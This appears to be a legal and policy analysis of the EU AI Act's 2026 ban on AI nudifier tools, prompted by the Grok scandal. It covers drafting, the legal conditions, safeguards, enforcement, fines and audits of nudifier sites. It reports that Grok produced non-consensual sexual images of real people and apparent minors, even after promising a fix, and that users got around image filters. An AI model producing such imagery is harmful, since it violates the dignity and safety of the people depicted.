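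The Omnibus was the largest piece of luck. The scandal broke about three weeks before Parliament appointed its rapporteurs, when both institutions could still add almost anything. The law also had a hard deadline. A calendar on the European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources* page, written before the committee vote, shows the amended rules entering into force on 1 August, one day before the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied. EU laws often take years, but this package moved unusually fast because almost everybody needed it by the summer. That also gave a few determined governments more leverage than they would have had over a separate law on nudifiers, which would have had no such deadline.

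If users had discovered Grok's image editing in August 2026, just after the Omnibus closed, the outrage would presumably have been the same. But supporters of a ban would have had to persuade the Commission to make a new proposal, which would have taken another eight months to become law even if it moved as fast as the Omnibus.

### The ban without Grok

Without the scandal, the Omnibus would very probably have passed with no ban. The Commission had not proposed one, most governments had not wanted one, and the member states and MEPs who cared about the subject would have struggled to make a ban a condition of passing a law about deadlines and paperwork. Finland's objection to anything that slowed the package would have been much harder to answer.

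Without the Grok scandal, the EU might still have banned nudifiers later. The Commission's review would have identified the gap at some point in 2026, and Britain's example would have strengthened the case for a ban. But governments have until June 2027 to put the directive on violence against women into national law, and they could have argued for seeing how it worked first. A ban around 2028 seems plausible, and so does no ban at all. Another company could also have caused a similar scandal in the meantime, because by 2026 many image models could make the same edits and somebody was likely to release one without adequate safeguards.

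The Next Web's description of the ban as "direct fallout from the Grok scandal" is fair, though the Omnibus explains why the ban came so fast. EDRi's complaint about haste is partly right, because legislators were reacting to one scandal and used the legislation that happened to be available. But the Commission had evidence of the problem and had been slow to report on it, which makes the speed easier to defend.

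Grok probably also affected which systems the ban covers. Before the scandal, apps built to undress people were the obvious target, and even France's wording of February 2026 covered only systems "designed to" produce the material. A ban on those alone would not have covered Grok, which caused the outcry. The amendments of 11 March covered any system that makes such images unless it has effective safety measures, an exemption that makes sense only if the legislators had general-purpose tools in mind.

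## What the ban prohibits, and whether it covers what Grok did

The ban covers general image tools such as Grok as well as apps built to undress people, but it applies only to realistic pictures of a person's intimate parts or of sexual activity. If the ban had been in force in early January 2026, xAI would very probably have broken it, because users were making such pictures of real people, mainly on Grok's website and in its app. The ban would not have covered most of the bikini pictures on X that started the scandal.

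### From the first drafts to the final text

Spain's proposal focused on harm to the person depicted. A test like this could have covered bikini pictures, because strangers can humiliate a woman with a picture that contains no nudity. But a company would have struggled to apply the test in advance. Whether a picture harms a woman depends on who she is, who sees it and what they do with it, and xAI knows little of this when a request arrives.

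France's draft focused on the system, prohibiting systems "designed to" produce sexual content without consent or child sexual abuse material. Authorities could check a system's design more easily, but xAI could have replied that it had designed Grok to answer questions and make all kinds of pictures. In comments compiled by the Council of the EU, Ireland supported a ban on systems that "enable the generation" of such material, which would clearly include Grok. But determined users can make almost any capable image generator produce a nude, so those words alone would also have covered companies that had taken every sensible precaution.

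The European Parliament described its March position as a ban on systems that create or alter "sexually explicit or intimate" images resembling an identifiable real person who has not consented. Systems with "effective safety measures" were exempt. The Council's position also covered child sexual abuse material, with a late exception for undercover police work.

The negotiators combined these approaches in May. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* lists the three things they agreed to prohibit: putting a system on the EU market for the purpose of creating such content, putting one on the market without reasonable safety measures against it, and using a system to create it. The first prohibition resembles France's draft and the second Parliament's.

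The published law differs from Parliament's description of its March position in several ways:

- "Intimate" images became images of "intimate parts". A picture of somebody in underwear is arguably intimate but usually shows no intimate parts, so this change probably put most of what Grok posted on X outside the ban.
- The ban covers video, audio and "similar material" as well as images.
- Consent has to be explicit and has to relate to the particular image.
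- "Effective" safety measures became "reasonable and adequate" ones. A provider can comply even if some prohibited images get through, but it must also correct misuse that it notices or that people report.
- The ban covers a general tool only if the prohibited output is foreseeable and users can reproduce it.
- Child sexual abuse material has its own prohibition, with an exception that depends on national law.

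### The conditions in order

The ban consists of two new points in Article 5(1) and two new paragraphs that limit them. Point (ba) deals with non-consensual intimate material and point (bb) with child sexual abuse material. Paragraph 1a sets out when a provider or deployer is responsible, and paragraph 1b exempts some changes to existing pictures. For point (ba), the European Union's legislators require all of the following:

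1. The material is realistic.
2. It shows an identifiable person.
3. It shows that person's intimate parts, or shows the person engaged in sexually explicit activities.
4. The person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to it.
5. The provider or deployer is responsible for it. A provider is responsible if such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer is responsible only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material.

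These conditions determine whether a system, or a use of it, is banned. Other laws deal with the pictures themselves. Keeping an existing fake nude of a colleague on a phone, for example, does not break Article 5. The summary in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) blurs this distinction by describing the ban as "prohibiting AI-generated non-consensual sexual and intimate content".

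The legislators explain most of the terms in recital 12 of the preamble. Realism depends on the person's face, voice or body, not the scene, so a believable nude of a politician on the moon counts. The body also need not match the person's real one, since image generators have no record of what a stranger looks like undressed. This avoids the doubt about faked nudes in the directive on violence against women. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, so it still allows Grok to depict a real person as a naked cartoon character.

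The law does not define "identifiable". People will rarely dispute the point when a user has Grok edit a photograph, since the face normally stays in the picture. It is harder to decide whether a woman is identifiable in a picture that has no face but is posted as a reply under her own photograph. Everybody reading the thread would know who the picture was supposed to show, but someone who saw only the picture would not.

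Intimate parts are "notably" the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts or nipples. The word "notably" suggests the list is incomplete.

X's terms of service do not satisfy the consent condition. A woman who posts a beach photograph licenses X to modify it, but she has not explicitly agreed to a nude version. Similarly, a performer who agreed to one nude picture has not agreed to another.

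Much of this detail appears only in the recitals in the preamble. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new provisions and refers companies to recitals 10 to 16 for clarification. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override an article. The recitals' list of intimate parts should cause little trouble, since nothing in Article 5 contradicts it.

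### What counts as an adequate safeguard

There is more tension between the article and the recital over safeguards. Paragraph 1a requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the prohibited material. Recital 12 allows measures that match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that stops most requests might meet the recital's standard without being reliable in the ordinary sense. Courts will probably follow the recital here, because no known safeguard works every time.

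The legislators give examples of safeguards for every stage of a system's life. Before release, a provider can clean the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests. While people are using the system, the provider can filter their requests and the finished pictures, restrict some uses and look for patterns of abuse. It can also let people report pictures and act on the reports.

A provider need not use all of these measures, only those that are reasonable for its system. But it must plan for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around its safeguards, unless those attempts require significant technical changes to the system. If people get around the safeguards anyway, the provider must take reasonable corrective action. The legislators suggest that a company that controls its system, for instance through a website, could follow up and report cases of misuse. xAI has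 this kind of control. A company that has published its model for download can do much less.

The state of the art depends partly on what competitors do. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI and Google, which block requests to show a person naked or in a sexual act, and adds that users can get around these blocks too. xAI's argument in Amsterdam that nobody can guarantee complete compliance is therefore true, but it is no defence under the new rules, which do not require a guarantee.

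### A dedicated nudifier

The ban most clearly covers an app made to undress people in photographs, because producing the prohibited material is its intended purpose. The provider can't avoid the ban by requiring permission in its terms of use, because under the AI Act a system's intended purpose depends on its advertising as well as its instructions. Even if an authority accepted the disclaimer, the app would fail the rule on safeguards, since a sentence in the terms of use doesn't stop customers from making the images.

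A nudifier could conceivably be lawful. In recital 12, the legislators expect the provider of a system intended for intimate images to distribute it in a way that allows consent to be reliably collected and proved. A service that checks an adult performer's identity and makes nudes only of her could perhaps meet this condition. The typical nudifier does not come close to meeting it. Köver describes one that offers the first few pictures for free and requires only an email address and an ordinary portrait.

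### Grok in early January 2026

xAI did not offer Grok for the purpose of undressing real people. Officially, even its "Spicy" mode had safeguards against that. A case against the company would therefore have to rely on the rule about foreseeable output and missing safeguards.

The output was foreseeable, since users had already made fake nudes with Grok Imagine in 2025 and child-safety groups had warned xAI.

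It also appears to have been reproducible. Many of the people in the explicit material that AI Forensics analysed may have been invented, but some were real politicians. The ban sets no minimum number of images, and users evidently obtained such pictures repeatedly.

Grok's safeguards were probably not adequate. In Reuters' tests, its competitors refused requests that Grok carried out, which suggests that xAI was behind the state of the art, although the reporters did not ask for full nudity. xAI's failure to correct the problem is more damaging, because Grok kept producing the pictures after its account had apologised and promised a fix.

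xAI could reply that some users worked hard to defeat its safeguards. That helps a provider only if they needed "significant technical modification". Users of Grok's website and app could not modify the model at all. They could only write requests and upload pictures, and the European Union's legislators expect a provider to anticipate foreseeable tricks of this kind.

According to Köver, if a general chatbot fails the test, the ban covers only the part that generates the prohibited content. Article 5 does not state this explicitly, but it is a sensible reading. Under that reading, xAI could have kept offering Grok as a chatbot in Europe while it repaired or withdrew the image generator.

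### Bikinis and transparent clothing

The most common request in the scandal was to put a woman in a bikini, which the ban mostly does not cover. Recital 12 excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. If Grok had produced nothing worse than ordinary bikini pictures, like the one of Julie Yukari that a stranger first requested, xAI would not have broken the ban.

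The legislators had a reason for leaving out edits that undress a real person down to swimwear or underwear. They mention try-on applications as a lawful use, and a shop's virtual changing room does much the same thing to a photograph as a harasser's bikini edit, except that the shop's customer has uploaded her own picture. The law could have reflected this difference by requiring consent for all such edits. Shops would have had little trouble with that rule, though it would have been harder to apply to ordinary fashion and holiday pictures. The omission was therefore a choice, and it leaves victims of the most typical abuse dependent on data protection law.

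Some bikini pictures fall under the ban. Exposed buttocks count as intimate parts, so an edit that puts somebody in a thong is probably covered. Reuters found that Grok had fully carried out some requests for extremely small bikinis. It is less clear which poses are covered, because the law does not define "sexually explicit activities", but a suggestive pose in ordinary swimwear is probably not enough.

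The ban is best read as prohibiting pictures in which intimate parts are visible through transparent clothing. A provider could argue that a breast under thin fabric is covered and therefore not "exposed". But recital 12 excludes pictures in which intimate parts "are not revealed", and see-through fabric reveals them. This matters because Fontana and colleagues still found edits of this kind on X in February and March.

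Nobody has sorted January's images by these criteria, so the share that the ban would have covered is unknown.

### Images of children

Point (bb) takes its definitions from Directive 2011/93/EU and differs from point (ba) in ways that matter for Grok:

| | Intimate material, point (ba) | Child sexual abuse material, point (bb) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is shown | An identifiable person of any age | A child, who may be invented |
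| What is shown | Intimate parts or sexually explicit activities | Sexually explicit conduct, or sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes |
| Consent | Makes the material lawful under the ban | Makes no difference |
| Exception | Edits that do not increase exposure | A "without right" defence in national law |

An ordinary picture of a girl in a bikini meets neither definition, because it shows no sexual organs and standing in swimwear is not sexually explicit conduct. A sexual pose could change that, but the directive does not define "sexually explicit conduct" either, so national courts may disagree about what counts. Many of the pictures of apparent minors on X were therefore probably outside the ban.

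If a picture of a real, identifiable girl in transparent clothes reveals her breasts, point (ba) covers it even if point (bb) does not, because breasts are intimate parts but not sexual organs. The sexual material from Grok's website that appeared to show minors is the clearest case for point (bb), and xAI could not have defended it by saying that the children did not exist.

The definitions that point (bb) borrows from the directive may change. Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in June 2026 to revise the directive, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an article by INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material. The new version, which still needs formal adoption, deals with AI-generated material, deepfakes, and AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. A wider definition in the directive would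 presumably widen the ban too.

### Changes to existing intimate pictures

Under paragraph 1b, an edit is not manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of a person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of a sexual act. For example, a man may use an AI tool to brighten a real nude photograph of his former girlfriend without this counting as manipulation. The European Union's legislators also mention changing the background, adding a text heading and improving the contrast. Without this exception, ordinary photo software would need to recognise every intimate picture and refuse to edit it.

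The exception in paragraph 1b does not cover edits that increase exposure, such as removing a blur or a black bar, so the ban applies to tools that do this to pictures of real people without their consent. Brightening a picture can also increase exposure if the original is too dark to show anything, and an authority should then judge the result, not the function's name. The exception also applies only to point (ba), so it does not exempt tools that enhance child sexual abuse material.

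A new background or caption can still be cruel. Adding a woman's name and employer to her nude photograph makes the abuse much worse, but the harm comes from publishing the photograph, which is a matter for criminal law and the platforms.

### Open-weight models and gateway sites

Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot filter requests or suspend users. The AI Act exempts some free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from Article 5. AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) calls for careful limits on liability and protection for legitimate uses. Köver explains that AlgorithmWatch feared that making developers liable for every conceivable misuse of an open model would paralyse research and leave the market to the largest companies.

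The final text partly addresses this concern. A developer is not responsible for output that requires significant technical modification, and when the authorities judge what the developer should have done about misuse, they must consider how it released the model. Köver says that anyone who deliberately alters an open model, such as by removing its safeguards, counts as the maker of a new system and is liable for it. That is clearly right for someone who then offers the altered model to others.

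The word "significant" will cause disputes. Retraining a model on thousands of pictures surely qualifies. Installing a small ready-made file could be argued either way, because it takes the user little effort but greatly changes the model's behaviour. A developer who publishes only a model, without any program for using it, might also argue that Article 5 does not apply, because it covers AI systems and a model is only one part of a system.

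Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and what they call gateway sites, which are pages about a named person, with a biography or portrait, that link directly to a nudifier. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and found 22 MEPs on such pages. The operator of a gateway site does not necessarily provide or use an AI system, so Article 5 as written probably doesn't apply to a page that only links to one. This is a gap, because the page identifies a victim and links to the tool, but a rule for websites and search engines would address it better than a ban on AI systems.

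### Safety testers and private users

The obvious way to test an image generator's safeguards is to ask for images it should refuse to make. For child sexual abuse material, the ban allows this where national law has a "without right" defence, which covers people who were entitled to do something that would otherwise be a crime. In recital 13, the European Union's legislators include legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban under this defence. But the AI Act does not itself create the defence, so a tester in a country that does not recognise it for this purpose would still risk prosecution.

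Point (ba) has no matching exception for pictures of adults, but the AI Act does not apply to testing before a system's release. After release, testers can use photographs of volunteers, as the Reuters reporters did with photographs of themselves. The person's actual consent is what matters, whatever the tester tells the system. EDRi's concern for security testers is therefore more serious for tests involving children, because nobody can consent to those.

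**Private users** are outside the ban on use because they are not deployers under the AI Act. The ban is more relevant to someone who uses another company's model to make fake nudes of celebrities and sells them.

A deployer breaks the ban only if it also intends to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected tool for a swimwear campaign does not break the ban, even if the tool occasionally produces a nude by accident. The provider is responsible for the missing safeguards.

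A person who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model and uses it alone at home is harder to classify. Under the AI Act, putting a system into service can include supplying it for one's own use, so an authority could in theory treat that person as a provider. That seems unlikely, and criminal law is better suited to such cases.

### The objection from free expression

EU legislators acknowledge in recital 14 that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They consider this justified because the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows anything the person has agreed to, and requires providers of general tools to take only reasonable measures. They also allow medical uses, including in emergencies when a patient can't consent.

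The ban has no exception for satire. A satirist can draw a head of government as a naked emperor or ask an image generator for a cartoon of him, but a provider must try to prevent a photorealistic version, even if everybody would understand the joke. By contrast, the AI Act's labelling rules relax the duty to label deepfakes that are evidently satirical or artistic.

This is a real but small loss, because few satirists depend on photorealistic nudity to make their point. Fake nudes can also silence people. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann use the term "silencing effect" for the way such images keep women out of democratic life. Shultz and colleagues found manipulated sexual images of eight MEPs online, all of them women. A politician who expects fake nudes whenever she becomes prominent has a reason to say less in public.

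Excessive filtering is a more serious problem, and recital 14 does not deal with it. But a provider worried about fines can still allow nudes of invented adults while refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph and blocking requests that name real people. This rule is crude and would stop a performer from making nude edits of her own photographs, but it would still allow most lawful erotic and artistic images.

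### Whether "reasonable and adequate" is too vague

EDRi doubted how well the law would separate tools made for abuse from general tools that people misuse. Whether the ban covers a general tool depends almost entirely on the words "reasonable and adequate". An image generator that received 100,000 requests a day to undress real people and blocked 99.9% of them would still produce 100 prohibited pictures a day. Recital 12 gives no figure for deciding whether that generator has "sufficiently" reduced the likelihood of such pictures.

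If the legislators had prescribed particular filters in July 2026, the list would soon have been out of date, and companies could have installed the filters without checking whether they worked. EU product-safety law has long used flexible terms such as "state of the art" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so authorities and courts have experience applying them. An app that undresses anyone on request lacks adequate safeguards under any reading of the rule, and Grok in early January probably did too. The uncertainty mostly affects companies that have made a serious effort and still let some pictures through.

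Those companies have a fair complaint about timing. Denmark had asked in February, in comments compiled by the Council of the EU, for guidance on the high-risk rules at least six months before they took effect. The Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines for the nudifier ban when it began to apply on 2 December 2026. The consultation runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so providers must comply for at least five weeks before they can see a final version. The final guidelines will not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice will have final authority to interpret the ban.

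## Who enforces the ban, and what it had changed by December 2026

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the ban against Grok, and national authorities enforce it against most dedicated nudifier apps. The national authorities have the harder job because the people behind nudifier websites are often anonymous or abroad, whereas X and xAI do business openly in Europe.

### Which authority supervises which tool

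In the final law, the European Union gives the AI Office sole responsibility for two groups of AI systems:

- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that are one themselves
- systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and critical infrastructure

Grok on X belongs to the first group. Grok's separate website and app belong to the second, because xAI made both the chatbot and its underlying models. The second group matters more for this ban because most of the nude and sexual material came from the website and app. If xAI still used Black Forest Labs' Flux model to generate images, as it did in 2024, it could dispute the AI Office's authority over Grok's image generation outside X.

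Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which supervise nearly everything else, including the typical nudifier, a small website running on someone else's model. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, calls these authorities the primary enforcers, and Köver describes the AI Office's role as coordination. Both descriptions are accurate for these websites but not for Grok. National authorities also supervise independent deployers, so if an advertising agency used Grok to make fake nudes of a celebrity, the agency would answer to its own country's authority.

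A national authority that suspects xAI of breaking the ban has to ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. This process could easily be too slow to catch another surge like January's. But the AI Office can also act on its own initiative or after a complaint from the public.

For other tools, a restriction in one country can lead to restrictions across the EU. Under the AI Act, if a national authority restricts a prohibited system that is also available elsewhere in the EU, the other countries and the Commission have 30 days to object. If nobody does, the other authorities must restrict the system too.

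### Coordination with the Digital Services Act

The AI Office can order xAI to explain Grok, give access to it, and keep documents. It can also inspect the company's premises in the EU and ultimately take the system off the market. Before finding a breach, it must send the company preliminary findings. It can also accept binding commitments and close the case. These steps resemble those of the DSA, under which the Commission's investigation of Grok on X was still open.

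Both laws apply to Grok on X. Under recital 32, a platform's DSA risk assessments and audits are the "first point of entry" for examining an AI system built into it. This is a poor starting point for Grok, because X had left it out of all three of its yearly assessments. The AI Office may investigate regardless of what the assessments contain.

The legislators also require the company's consent before an authority can use information from a DSA case to enforce the AI Act. The Commission ordered X in January to preserve its internal documents about Grok, but the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, would probably have to request them again for a case of its own. This protects the company's rights of defence but duplicates some of the Commission's work.

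The Commission can open cases under both laws despite the rule against punishing somebody twice for the same conduct. Recital 32 requires the authorities to consult each other and take account of any final fine for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate. Double punishment is not an issue for January's images, because the AI Office can't use the ban to punish conduct from before it applied. If Grok undressed people on X in 2027, the Commission could investigate both the missing safeguards and the platform's handling of the risk, but it could not simply add one maximum fine to the other.

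### Fines

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky explains. The difference is large:

- For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, 7% is €70 million. That is more than €35 million, so the maximum is €70 million.
- For a small firm with a turnover of €4 million, 7% is €280,000. That is less than €35 million, so the maximum is €280,000.

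The Omnibus gives "small mid-caps", firms slightly too big to count as medium-sized, the lower maximum fine for most breaches but not for prohibited practices. A mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could therefore face a fine of €35 million, or 35% of its turnover, while a company with a turnover above €500 million risks at most 7%.

Authorities will rarely impose the maximum fine, and even that might not deter a profitable nudifier with a turnover of €4 million, which could treat a single €280,000 fine as a business expense. An order to leave the market is a greater threat to such a firm. The fine is a serious threat to xAI, especially because it has merged into a larger group whose whole turnover could count towards the maximum. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its orders, or about €137,000 a day for a company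 with an annual turnover of €1 billion.

### Readiness on 2 December

In late September, 119 MEPs signed a letter to the Commission and the member states asking for enforcement from the first day, according to Grüne (2026), a press release from Austria's Greens. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, repeated the demand when she opened the October session, as The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026) reports.

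A week before the ban took effect, 81 MEPs from the Green, Left, liberal and social democratic groups wrote to the Commission again. They warned that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not appointed an authority to enforce it, although the deadline had been 2 August 2025. According to Grüne's *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (2026), they wanted the Commission to look for nudifiers itself instead of waiting for complaints, and to threaten the three countries with infringement proceedings. They also asked for the EU budget to fund enforcement and victims' hotlines permanently from 2028.

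The missing national authorities affect enforcement against nudifier websites but not against Grok, which the AI Office supervises in every member state. An Austrian woman who finds a nudifier website has no national authority to complain to, and if Germany restricted the site, Austria would have no authority that could do the same. Infringement proceedings often take years, so they would not fix this quickly.

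Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, has enforced the AI Act since the summer and received more than 40 new staff positions for it, according to a Tagesspiegel report cited by Köver. Those employees have to enforce the whole Act, including the ban on nudifier apps. On the morning of 2 December, people in Germany could still open nine of the ten most popular nudifier websites.

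### The ten largest nudifier websites

That figure comes from Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, an Indicator investigation with the researcher Benjamin Shultz. The same nine sites were reachable from Italy. Together, the ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total.

The two men uploaded a photorealistic, AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. None of the ten sites rejected the picture for its content. Eight began to undress her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Grüne's *9 von 10 der größten Nudify-Plattformen trotz EU-Verbot weiter online* (2026) gives the last figure as five. The sites relied mainly on checkboxes and pop-up warnings to deal with consent. Shultz told WIRED that the ban was so far "functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition", according to Bot Mutiny's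 *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026).

The test doesn't strictly prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects only identifiable people and the woman in the picture did not exist. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either to see how the sites process uploads or to have legal protection for testing them with donated photographs of real people. Both would help, but a regulator could start without them, because a user ticking a checkbox doesn't prove that the person depicted consented.

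The ban's first morning is too little evidence to call it a failure. Still, the EU had published the law in July, so the operators had more than four months to add safeguards or block European visitors. Most evidently did not expect trouble. One of the ten sites was unreachable, which may have nothing to do with the ban.

### First steps by the Commission

Before the Grok scandal, the Commission had already asked Google's and Apple's app stores a question similar to those it sent Google, Apple and Meta on 2 December. It asked how they managed the risk of users, including minors, downloading harmful apps, and named "nudify apps" as an example. Digital Policy Alert dates the request to Apple to 10 October 2025. Nearly fourteen months later, the Commission was still asking questions, although a law now prohibited the apps.

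Meta has the most to explain because it can earn money directly from nudifiers. Mantzarlis and Shultz found advertisements on Meta's services for the platform behind one of the ten websites. The 81 MEPs had asked the Commission to extend its existing DSA proceedings against Meta to cover such advertisements, and to open a new case over how the company handles the risk of gender-based violence.

No authority appears to have announced a case under the new ban, against a nudifier or against Grok, by 4 December. The ban had applied for only two days by then, so the lack of cases means little. A case against Grok would also need evidence of what it has produced since 2 December, and the latest public assessments of its output are from June.

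### The audit of MEPs' names

Shultz and colleagues at Agora Digitale Transformation, a Berlin think tank, have provided the best evidence of where these images end up. Between 26 and 30 September 2026, they searched for the names of all 720 MEPs on 200 websites known to host deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or intrusive candid photographs of women in public life. They set up ten custom Google search engines, each covering 20 sites, and sorted the results into categories without downloading any sexual images.

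They found 50 MEPs "depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography", 46 of them women. That is about one in six of Parliament's women. The numbers for the separate categories add up to more than 50 because an MEP can appear in several:

| What the search found | MEPs | What a ban on AI systems can do |
|---|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image that is still online | 8 | Prevent new images, but not remove this one |
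| A page about the MEP that links to a nudifier | 22 | Shut down the nudifier, but probably not the page |
| An active page, source pictures or a request for images under the MEP's name | 11 | Make it harder for somebody to fulfil the request |
| A search result whose content is gone or never existed | 37 | Nothing |
| A search result for a site that has been taken down | 26 | Nothing |

The researchers found live manipulated images of only eight of the 50 MEPs. For 46 of the 50 (not the same 46 as the women), they found leftover search results. Some of these may never have led to an image, because websites also use politicians' names to attract visitors. The results can still do harm, since anyone who searches for an affected MEP may see the MEP's name next to the title of a pornographic page.

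The method probably also misses a good deal, because it can find only what Google has indexed under a politician's name on the chosen sites. That excludes private chats and images without a name. MEPs are also unusual victims, and a search like this would never find a fake nude of a schoolgirl that her classmates share in a group chat. The audit therefore can't be used to estimate how common the abuse is in general, and it doesn't show which tools made the images.

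The audit's finding about women is more robust. Greens/EFA's *Protect women from AI nudifier apps* cites research that found sexualised deepfakes of 147 politicians in Europe, of whom 138 (94%) were women, compared with 92% in the audit of MEPs. Metsola told Parliament that such websites had targeted 60 members, ten more than in the audit.

### How far a ban on tools can reach

Shultz and colleagues describe most of the sites they examined as small and often outside the EU. The AI Act covers foreign providers too, but collecting fines from them can be difficult. The researchers point to the GDPR, which requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU. Authorities can rarely enforce that duty against operators they can't identify.

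The authorities can also order internet companies to restrict access to a website if it poses a serious risk and nothing else works. This power comes from the EU's general rules on market surveillance, which also cover AI systems. It seems the most promising way to deal with a nudifier whose operator is anonymous. Determined users can get around a block, but a teenager who wants to use one of these apps on a classmate on impulse may well not bother.

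The websites also depend on companies that are easy to find. According to Grüne, all ten sites in the December test used the internet services company Cloudflare, eight let people log in with a Google account, and at least five accepted payment through services such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. Article 5 does not directly make these companies responsible, because they do not provide the nudifier. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to require hosts, payment providers, app stores and domain registrars to check whom they serve. Without such a rule, much depends on whether these companies cooperate, though they should find it harder to justify serving a product that is now illegal in the EU.

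The ban probably doesn't cover gateway sites, which link to nudifiers. This gap limits enforcement less than it might, because links to a nudifier are useless once it is gone. However, an operator can replace it with another one.

Open-weight models make nudifier websites easy to replace. At least two of the ten websites sent uploaded photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. A regulator can act against a website without involving Alibaba, but someone else can then build a similar site on the same model. The ban also can't remove copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

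Authorities have closed offshore sites before. In June 2026 they seized CFAKE, a site that hosted fake nudes of well-known women. Nearly four months later, Google searches for the names of ten MEPs still returned results from it. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines remove every result for a website once authorities have seized it. This would take little effort and would have removed many of the results in their audit, but it requires rules for search engines, not for AI systems.

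The ban is most useful against companies that have business to lose in Europe. If the AI Office enforces it, xAI has a strong reason to keep Grok from making nudes of real people, and every other large provider of image tools has the same reason to restrict its own. For dedicated nudifiers, the realistic aim is to make them harder to find, pay for and run. That would still prevent a lot of abuse, since many people use these sites because they are easy to use.

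### The missing deadline for removing images

Shultz and colleagues criticise EU law for setting no fixed deadline for platforms to remove intimate deepfakes. They contrast this with new rules in the United States and Britain, which require removal within 48 hours. The DSA requires only prompt action, and the Omnibus adds no deadline.

Supporters of the ban can reply that it targets the tools, so there are fewer images to remove. Kitson reports that Michael McNamara said victims had for too long been left to seek a remedy after discovering a picture, and that "now we are stopping it at source". EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, points out that search engines can index a posted image faster than anyone can track it down.

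The Grok scandal supports McNamara's argument. At the rate the New York Times estimated, Grok would have posted about 400,000 more sexualised images of women before the first 48-hour deadline expired. When a regulator can control the tool, preventing such images is better than removing them.

Prevention does nothing about pictures that already exist or that come from tools beyond the regulators' reach. A removal deadline could have helped Maddie, the student whose reports X ignored or rejected in January, because it would have applied to X even if the pictures had come from an anonymous website. But a strict deadline may also lead platforms to delete lawful pictures after false reports because they have no time to check. It would do little against the offshore sites in the MEP audit, whose operators could ignore a removal order as easily as the ban.

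The critics have identified a real gap in EU law, but that gap is not a good argument against the ban. The US and British rules apply to services that host images, which the EU regulates through the DSA. Parliament and the Council could add a deadline to the DSA without changing the ban.
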